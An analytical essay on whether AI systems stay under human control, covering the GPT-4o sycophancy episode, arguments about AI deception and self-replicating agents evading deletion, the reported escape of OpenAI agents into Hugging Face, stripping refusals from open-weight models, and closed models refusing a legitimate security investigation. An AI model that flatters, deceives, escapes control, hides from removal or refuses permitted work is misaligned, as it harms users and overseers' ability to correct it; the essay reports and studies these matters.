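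Cowen says the data already show both usefulness and flattery, but he doesn't cite any. There is some evidence for flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that praised users' ideas and endorsed their doubts and impulses with little regard for whether they were sensible. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that in training it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of another reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

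Here the ratings favoured flattery, which many people objected to once they saw it clearly. Users who gave a thumbs-up were rating a single answer, not asking for a chatbot that agrees with everything. The developer then overruled the ratings, as a breeder could. It later trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on its own test. Some of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o may have missed the flattery.

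Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the preference directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including in some cases where the user described deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a written dispute and read an AI's reply. In the other, about 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that took the user's side or one that did not.

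After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as fair or objective.

These percentages are differences on rating scales, so they don't mean that 13% more people would come back, and nobody tracked what the participants did afterwards. The topic also favoured flattery, because people in a quarrel like to hear that they are right. Flattery is less useful to someone trying to fix a program. Still, the experiment supports the prediction that people who choose what they like will get flattery, though it gives no evidence that they will get systems that seek power.

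The evidence fits less well with the idea that people stay in control by choosing which systems to use. If users mistake flattery for objectivity, they can keep choosing flattering systems without knowing it. Flattery can also have some of the effects that Hendrycks expects from a drive for self-preservation. The campaign to keep GPT-4o delayed its retirement, although, as far as the public record shows, the model hadn't asked anyone to defend it. A system is harder to switch off when people are attached to it, whether or not it has any goals, and nobody could retire an equally flattering open model.

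### Failures too rare for a test

A short version of Boudry's criticism appeared in *PNAS* in the summer of 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests miss rare failures.

The arithmetic supports them. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, then

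chance that a test of n conversations shows no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss this about 90% of the time, and a developer would need to test about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily. These estimates hold only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. If it fails only in situations that the testers didn't think of, a larger test won't help. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was common, but OpenAI hadn't measured it.

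Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that AI developers judge by outward behaviour and that this carries risks, but he points out that breeders always did the same. People bred dogs for thousands of years with no knowledge of genetics. This is true, but breeding had accidents too. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer who grows a bad potato loses one crop and perhaps harms the neighbours, whereas millions of people may be using identical copies of a bad model the day after its release.

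The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, and that systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive. He says they learned from text by people who lie, so they write lies where a story calls for them. He argues that real deception serves something whose survival is at stake. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't intend to deceive, but genes for more misleading patterns leave more copies. He sees no such feedback in a deployed language model, because its future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

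The thumbs-up ratings at least come close to such a loop. They helped to shape the model, and OpenAI would probably have kept the update if users had gone on liking it and nobody had complained. If people reward answers that only seem good, and developers keep and build on the models that give them, then misleading behaviour leads to more copies. By Boudry's own account of the moth, nobody has to intend this. He has a good reply, which the end of the episode supports. He argues that developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining their models, so behaving badly reduces a model's chances of spreading. A single update is also far from many generations of selection. But developers can retrain only against behaviour they have detected. If testing removes obvious deception and misses the subtle kind, the models that remain will include more of the subtle kind.

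Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is near, citing the experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines. Selection would also require a population of such copies that persists and varies, and they acknowledge that the results do not yet come from evolution.

The rest of the reply appeals to precaution. It quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. If the possible harm includes the collapse of human society, the biologists argue, policy should follow the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can also kill people. Countries that avoided nuclear power burned more coal and gas, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although Covid caused many more of them. But he is open to an exception for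 irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is the measure that matters most to the biologists. Evidence about evolution can help people decide how much to give up to avoid an unlikely disaster, but the decision also depends on their values.

### Does eradication breed resistance?

Both sides also agree that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be hard to remove. In a passage that Boudry quotes with approval, Müller and his co-authors compare controlling such systems to treating an infection with antibiotics. Unless the drug kills all the bacteria, the resistant ones are more likely to survive and multiply. They write that any control of evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will likewise select for the ability to get around it.

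Suppose 1,000 ordinary copies of a self-replicating agent are running on the internet, along with 16 that are better at avoiding detection. Every month, defenders find and delete 90% of the ordinary copies but only 25% of the others. The survivors then double in number.

| Month | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 16 | 1,016 | 2% |
| 1 | 200 | 24 | 224 | 11% |
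| 2 | 40 | 36 | 76 | 47% |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 62 | 87% |
| 4 | 2 | 81 | 83 | 98% |

The total number of copies falls for three months, so the campaign seems to be working. By the fourth month the total is rising again, and nearly all the remaining copies are hard to find. Defenders who counted only the total would learn of the problem late.

The claim that only perfect control can avoid this is too strong, however. A type of copy dies out if

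(1 − share removed) × growth between removals < 1

If copies double every month, defenders need to remove more than half of each type each month, including the most resistant. Doctors eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because they kept each outbreak from infecting enough new people to sustain itself. Partial control fails when some variant multiplies faster than defenders can remove it, which depends on both how fast the copies multiply and how well they hide.

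Resistance also has to vary between agents and be inherited. If every agent runs the same weights with the same instructions, none is better than another at avoiding detection, and those that survive do so by luck. Variation could come from agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools. AI systems could also pass on what they had learned, which animals can't do through their genes, as Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out. An agent that discovered a good hiding place could send its location to all its copies at once, so resistance might spread much faster than in the table.

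Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. He considers computer viruses the closest comparison. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, yet after decades viruses have still not caused a truly catastrophic outcome. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt feral ones.

The record of computer viruses is encouraging about defence, but it provides little evidence about evolution. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves listed most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection, because they copy themselves without producing new variants. Viruses mostly improve when a programmer writes a better one. An agent that could find new weaknesses and pass them on could improve without a programmer, but it would also need far more hardware than a virus, which would make it easier to find.

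One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred to be friendly, and that they keep many of those traits after generations on their own. An escaped AI system would likewise begin with the habits its developers had trained into it, unless someone had removed them by fine-tuning before it escaped. How long it kept them would depend on whether they helped or hindered its copies.

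### Signs that control had been lost

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use without measurements. They propose checking an AI system for five properties. Checking the systems people use today gives mixed results.

| Property | Where it exists today |
|---|---|
| Starts new copies by itself | In experiments, mostly on instruction and against weak defences |
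| Passes on instructions, memories, tools or weights | Common, for example in OpenClaw's files and in fine-tuned models |
| Produces variants | Common, though people usually start the process |
| Faces selection through ratings, tests, sales or survival | Common, with people or the tests they wrote as the selectors |
| Can act through browsers, cloud services or other software | Common among agents |

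The first property separates most of today's systems from an ecosystem. A laboratory demonstration isn't enough to show that humans have lost control. Stronger evidence would be a population of agents that nobody pays for or deliberately keeps online, in which new copies appear faster than people can remove them. If later copies were also harder to remove than earlier ones, and their descendants inherited this difference, selection for resistance to removal would have begun.

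People could also lose control while still doing all the copying, if a trait became more common over several generations of models even though developers and users were trying to select against it. Flattery is a good trait to watch because researchers can measure it. If it kept rising in new models after developers had trained against it and users had learned to recognise it, the comparison with dog breeding would look weak. If it fell and stayed low, Boudry could fairly claim that domestication was working. The figures for GPT-5 suggest a fall, but they come from its developer and cover only the change from one model to the next.

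Bad behaviour alone doesn't show that an AI system has become feral. A reader of Boudry's second essay argued that the distinction between domesticated and feral had collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did lose control of what the agents did, but it had started them, and they did not go on to found a population that reproduced without it. A domesticated system can still do harm, just as a guard dog can bite a visitor.

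Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems might plan their own successors with at least as much foresight as human designers, so a loss of human control would not have to lead to blind evolution. Such systems could change very quickly and in large steps, so a gradual rise in some trait would not be a reliable warning. Investigators would have to establish who or what had decided to make each copy. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for this purpose, covering instructions, memories and tools as well as weights.

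## Can a released model be recalled or contained?

Investigators could use records of descent to trace where a troublesome copy came from, but someone would still have to stop it. A closed model can be stopped quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable it worldwide, together with Mythos 5, a version without the computer-security safeguards. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the department cited a reported way around Fable's safeguards and concerns about foreign access. Anthropic publicly disputed the order but complied within hours. The withdrawal was reversible, since Hugging Face was able to try Fable again in July.

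No developer could carry out such an order for weights that people have already downloaded.

| What the developer wants to do | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice misuse | Checks requests as they arrive | Sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Stop one user | Closes the account | Can't reach the user's copy |
| Correct a fault | Replaces the model for everyone at once | Can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
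| Withdraw the model | Stops every instance on servers it controls | Can only remove its own download page |

Even after a developer withdraws a closed model, imitations that rivals trained on its answers may remain. The power to withdraw a model can also deter customers. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the suspension raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 four days after the order. A business that has suddenly lost access to a model has a good reason to choose an open-weight one, because nobody can switch it off.

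### Copies that deletion doesn't reach

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), concludes that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. Deleting the original stops new downloads from one page but doesn't affect copies on other people's disks.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced a ban on models made to depict real people. Users had made many of these models to generate sexual images of women who had not consented. The site gave uploaders short notice and then deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how hundreds of users organised to save them. They put more than 5,000 back online at Hugging Face, some with a program that transferred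 models in batches.

Roughly a tenth of the deleted models were therefore public again, and nobody knows how many others people kept privately. The threat of deletion seems to have prompted much of this copying. A ban without notice would have given the archivists less time, though people who already had the files could still have re-uploaded them.

The new copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists ran a separate website where users could look up a deleted model by its old name, old address or hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files always have the same one. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had compiled a list of deleted models and their hashes, which 404 Media's reporter used to find the copies. Hugging Face could use such a list to block uploads of exact copies.

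A hash identifies only exact copies, because fine-tuning or quantising a model changes the hash completely. Investigators then have to compare the weights themselves, using the methods for inferring parentage, or look for a watermark the developer added. Every downloader of an open-weight model normally gets the same file, so a watermark can identify the model but not the person who passed it on. Watermarks are more useful when a developer gives each early customer a differently marked copy. As with stolen weights, none of this works unless investigators can examine the copy, and identifying it doesn't stop it from running.

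### Safeguards after release

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can remove this training. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. He may be exaggerating about obscure models, but such versions are common. The American radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with one label for such versions, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, using three labels, but doesn't explain who counted them. CBS News found more than 8,000 by searching for a single term.

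These figures use different labels and searches, so they don't reliably show a trend. They also count several versions of the same model and miss models that the uploader didn't label. The labelled models make up only about 0.2 to 0.3% of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face. Even this small share could still matter if one of them is very capable, because a single copy is enough to supply everyone who wants it.

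Removing a model's refusals makes its existing skills available for any purpose, though it doesn't add new ones. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic tested Z.ai's newer open model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. The model wrote a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, after the researchers had removed its safeguards, it complied with every harmful request. The browser flaws were already public, so people who keep their browsers up to date should be safe from most of these attacks.

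Many people who download such models probably don't intend any harm. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a computer-security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and a platform offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. The host therefore has some influence over how easy misuse is, though it can't prevent it.

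Hugging Face's content policy leaves much to interpretation. It forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. It also forbids content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove files, suspend accounts and extend its moderation to new kinds of content. However, a general model without refusals will write malicious code if asked, and whether its uploader designed it for that purpose is debatable.

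In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for computer attacks. The same uploader still offered another version that didn't refuse requests, which users could get just by accepting some conditions. Other models advertised for attacks also remained. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the rest.

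Hugging Face's record with sexual deepfakes is similar. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some of the tools journalists had reported to it, but many others were still there in June 2026. The policy clearly forbids these tools, so vague wording can't fully explain the incomplete removals.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, a service that runs models on the company's own servers, because it could check each result before showing it. But the European non-profit AI Forensics found such checks on only 3% of the Spaces it examined, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. This suggests that a host may do little to limit misuse even when it has the technical means.

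Nvidia may soon be responsible for these decisions. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer and not to require its own chips. It also said it could help improve the platform's safety, but didn't say how it would moderate models. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep them easy to find. It also has more money for moderation, and more to lose from a scandal, than Hugging Face does on its own.

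### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove refusals, a developer can instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text, and for the others they removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

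The filtering had two steps. A program first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of those used in the main part of training. For part of the data in one version, a small language model then read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version skipped this second step and removed everything the program had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

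The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the original test, a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

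The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training. The models still showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

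O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best of these earlier methods, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal processing. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before anyone altered the weights, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident.

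However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool, and circuit breaking made this harder. The two methods worked best together, but even the combination failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text. Adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training data brought no clear benefit and often increased the filtered models' scores.

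The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $50 to $100 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. The text costs much more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This is a real obstacle for one person acting alone, but if anyone overcomes it and publishes the resulting model, everyone else can copy it for free.

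Filtering seems to work best when the danger comes from precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were not consistently harder to turn to harmful behaviour. Computer security is likely to be difficult too, because programs and their flaws appear throughout the text from which a model learns to code. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, so filtering would have removed an ability the developer wanted. The biology result is also limited to small models that could not compete with other open models of their size. Filtering is the most promising protection for open weights that has detailed test results, but a developer has to choose it before training begins.

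### The time a delay buys

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During this time, selected security companies could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a very permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register for their most capable cybersecurity models.

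Early access can help defenders considerably. SecureWorld reports that the companies Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos in April had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and two weeks is a short time for that. Z.ai's better safeguards also mattered less once people had the weights, since a version without refusals was on Hugging Face by early October.

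Keeping a model closed permanently gives more time, but only until somebody else publishes an equally capable one. Estimates of how long that takes vary with the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government centre that tests AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on a range of tests. The only scores for GLM-5.3 are Z.ai's own, and the reporters Baptista and Chen note that nobody has independently verified them.

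| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General capability, estimated by Epoch AI in May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Computer-security tasks, estimated by AISI in July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, computer security (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, finding known flaws (Z.ai's figures) | Under 3 months |

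The last comparison understates the lag. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 were about equal at finding flaws (84.5% and 83.8%), but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The comparison also counts from June, but selected companies had been using the earlier version of Mythos since April, so it leaves out two months in which defenders already had a similar model.

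A lag of four to seven months is long enough to find and repair many flaws in widely used software, but probably not in hospital equipment or factory controls that owners rarely update. The lag would grow if Z.ai and its competitors stopped publishing weights, even if Anthropic and OpenAI changed nothing.

Hardware further delays people with little money. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, and would take up 372 GB at 4 bits per weight. Holding it would take at least five data-centre chips with 80 GB each, while a large gaming card has about 32 GB. However, one reader of Hugging Face's account of the July break-in wrote that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run the model, which is plausible because each has 128 GB of memory.

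This barrier can also fall quickly. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, and would need only 160 GB at 4 bits per weight. The name of one of the versions without refusals that Stokel-Walker found suggests that it already uses a 4-bit format. People can also distil a large model into a smaller one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card reached the level of the best closed models within about a year.

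A column in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and recommends better security for government and business systems instead. The forecast is reasonable, but delaying criminals' access still helps if people use the time to make those improvements. The argument is also weaker for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect a population from a new disease.

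### An investigation with an open model

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a strong argument for open weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and closed models blocked part of the investigation because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

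Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. They also avoided sending the attacker's data and the stolen credentials to another company. The attack came from closed models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released, although OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing.

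Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers of those models could solve part of the problem by registering defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would not help an investigator who can't share the data or whose supplier has just had to withdraw the model. The disclosure names Z.ai's original GLM-5.2, so Hugging Face's staff apparently didn't need a version with its refusals removed. The incident therefore supports access to capable open models more than it supports hosting thousands of unrestricted ones.

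The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that it makes safeguards easier to develop and thought it at least as likely to make them harder. One successful investigation can't settle this, since the same kind of access also helps people looking for flaws to exploit. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Organisations that follow this advice will each have a copy that no developer can withdraw, and a good reason to keep it.

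## Who answers for copies that the developer no longer controls?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model it trained under a permissive licence. A stranger fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses anything, a website hosts the result, and someone else downloads it and runs it at home. If that copy then helps someone do harm, AI laws place most of the duties on the company, even though by then it can do the least about it.

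### The four parties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who places the model on the European market. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A common estimate of the training computation is

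operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For the model in the example this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the company is a provider.

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and Article 54 exempts them from naming a representative in the EU. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to negotiate separate terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, notes that new Chinese licences require separate agreements with some large commercial users.

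The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if more than 10²⁵ operations were used to train it. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese models, so these duties probably apply to a few of them.

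The stranger almost certainly doesn't become a provider. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and even then they answer only for the change. In the example, the stranger would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. A fine-tune on a billion tokens uses a 5,000th of that. The Swiss team's work to add images and sound to Apertus took a quarter of the original GPU-hours, so an outsider who did the same would probably have stayed below the threshold too.

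The computation used to change a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the change makes the model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The rule therefore misses the people whose changes matter most for safety. A much lower threshold would cover them, but it would also cover thousands of hobbyists who only want a model to write in a different style and couldn't afford to test it for systemic risk.

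Under the guidelines, a model's provider is whoever has it uploaded to a repository, not the company that runs the repository. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires a host to offer a way to report illegal content, and makes the host liable for such content only if it knows about it and fails to act. The law also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. A general model without refusals is usually legal, so a complaint about one may not oblige the host to do anything.

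Article 2 of the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law still applies to what they do with the model, but the Act doesn't require them to update, register or delete it.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return or disablement. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do little more than try to get copies returned or disabled, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the stranger or the person at home who has one.

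Someone harmed by the copy may also seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer, however little computing the change took, so the stranger could owe damages even where the AI Act doesn't cover them. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This will usually protect a hobbyist who gives a fine-tune away, but not a company that builds it into a product.

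### The same model in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so state laws are the nearest comparison. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is 16 times the number of operations used to train the model in the example, and none of the four parties would have duties under the law. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had exceeded the threshold.

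A developer of larger models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of the weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. These rules don't cover someone who fine-tunes another developer's model unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

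New York's legislature originally went further. The version of its RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 counted the theft, accidental release or escape of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Before signing the bill, the governor negotiated amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The earlier version would have done more to make thefts known.

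The federal government has shown greater power over closed models. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 by sending the company an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners, and access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

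In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that placed export controls on chips and certain closed weights, as described in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May and never enforced it. The rule would not have applied to the model in the example anyway, because the model's weights were public.

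### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 American officials considered restricting models that anyone could already download. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's response to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration was also considering sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models. The Times report also claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

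The letter from more than 70 companies defending open weights followed on 24 July. OpenAI signed it later, and by August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 200 signatories, including Hugging Face, GitHub and OpenClaw.

The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, partly because defenders need capable models. They argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Customers who hold the weights are not locked into one supplier. The signatories ask the government to give startups more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

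Many of the signatories sell open models, access to them, or the chips they run on. This doesn't make their argument wrong, and the suspension of Fable had just shown that depending on a single supplier is a problem. But the letter gives no evidence that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do.

Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days later that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government also publishes weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He also worries about criminals and terrorists. He thinks open weights can increase this risk because nobody can monitor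 or withdraw them, but that banning American businesses from using them would mostly restrict people who weren't planning an attack.

That is a good argument against a ban as a defence against crime, but it doesn't address concerns about dependence on Chinese suppliers, which a ban on business use would reduce. A ban could also reduce the number of new open models by making them less profitable to develop, though American companies would pay higher prices as a result.

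Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips, measures against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A test before release is the last chance to stop every copy. It would cost small developers nothing if less capable models were exempt, as he suggests. But an American testing requirement wouldn't prevent a company in Beijing from publishing a model, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to some of it, because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten China too.

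On 4 August, by contrast, White House officials told American developers that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new voluntary tests, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. The exemption is odd for safety, because the government would test only closed models, which developers can withdraw, unlike open ones.

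By November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the programming tool Cursor based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Companies can disclose this only if they know what they are running. Most models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model, so a business using one several steps removed from the original may not know where it came from.

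The House Homeland Security Committee raised the same difficulty on 20 November, when it compared Chinese models with the Huawei equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Models are harder to find and remove than radios on masts, because a company can download a model once, rename it and pass it on inside other products.

### Fewer chips for the next model

So far the US government has regulated the hardware. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of 16 November for data centres outside China that rent computing to Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give these companies access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers.

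This limit makes it much harder to train a successor, but hardly affects anyone who wants to run copies of an existing model. By a rough calculation, 750 chips would need just over two years to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, if each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The same chips have enough memory to hold 37 running instances of Kimi K3.

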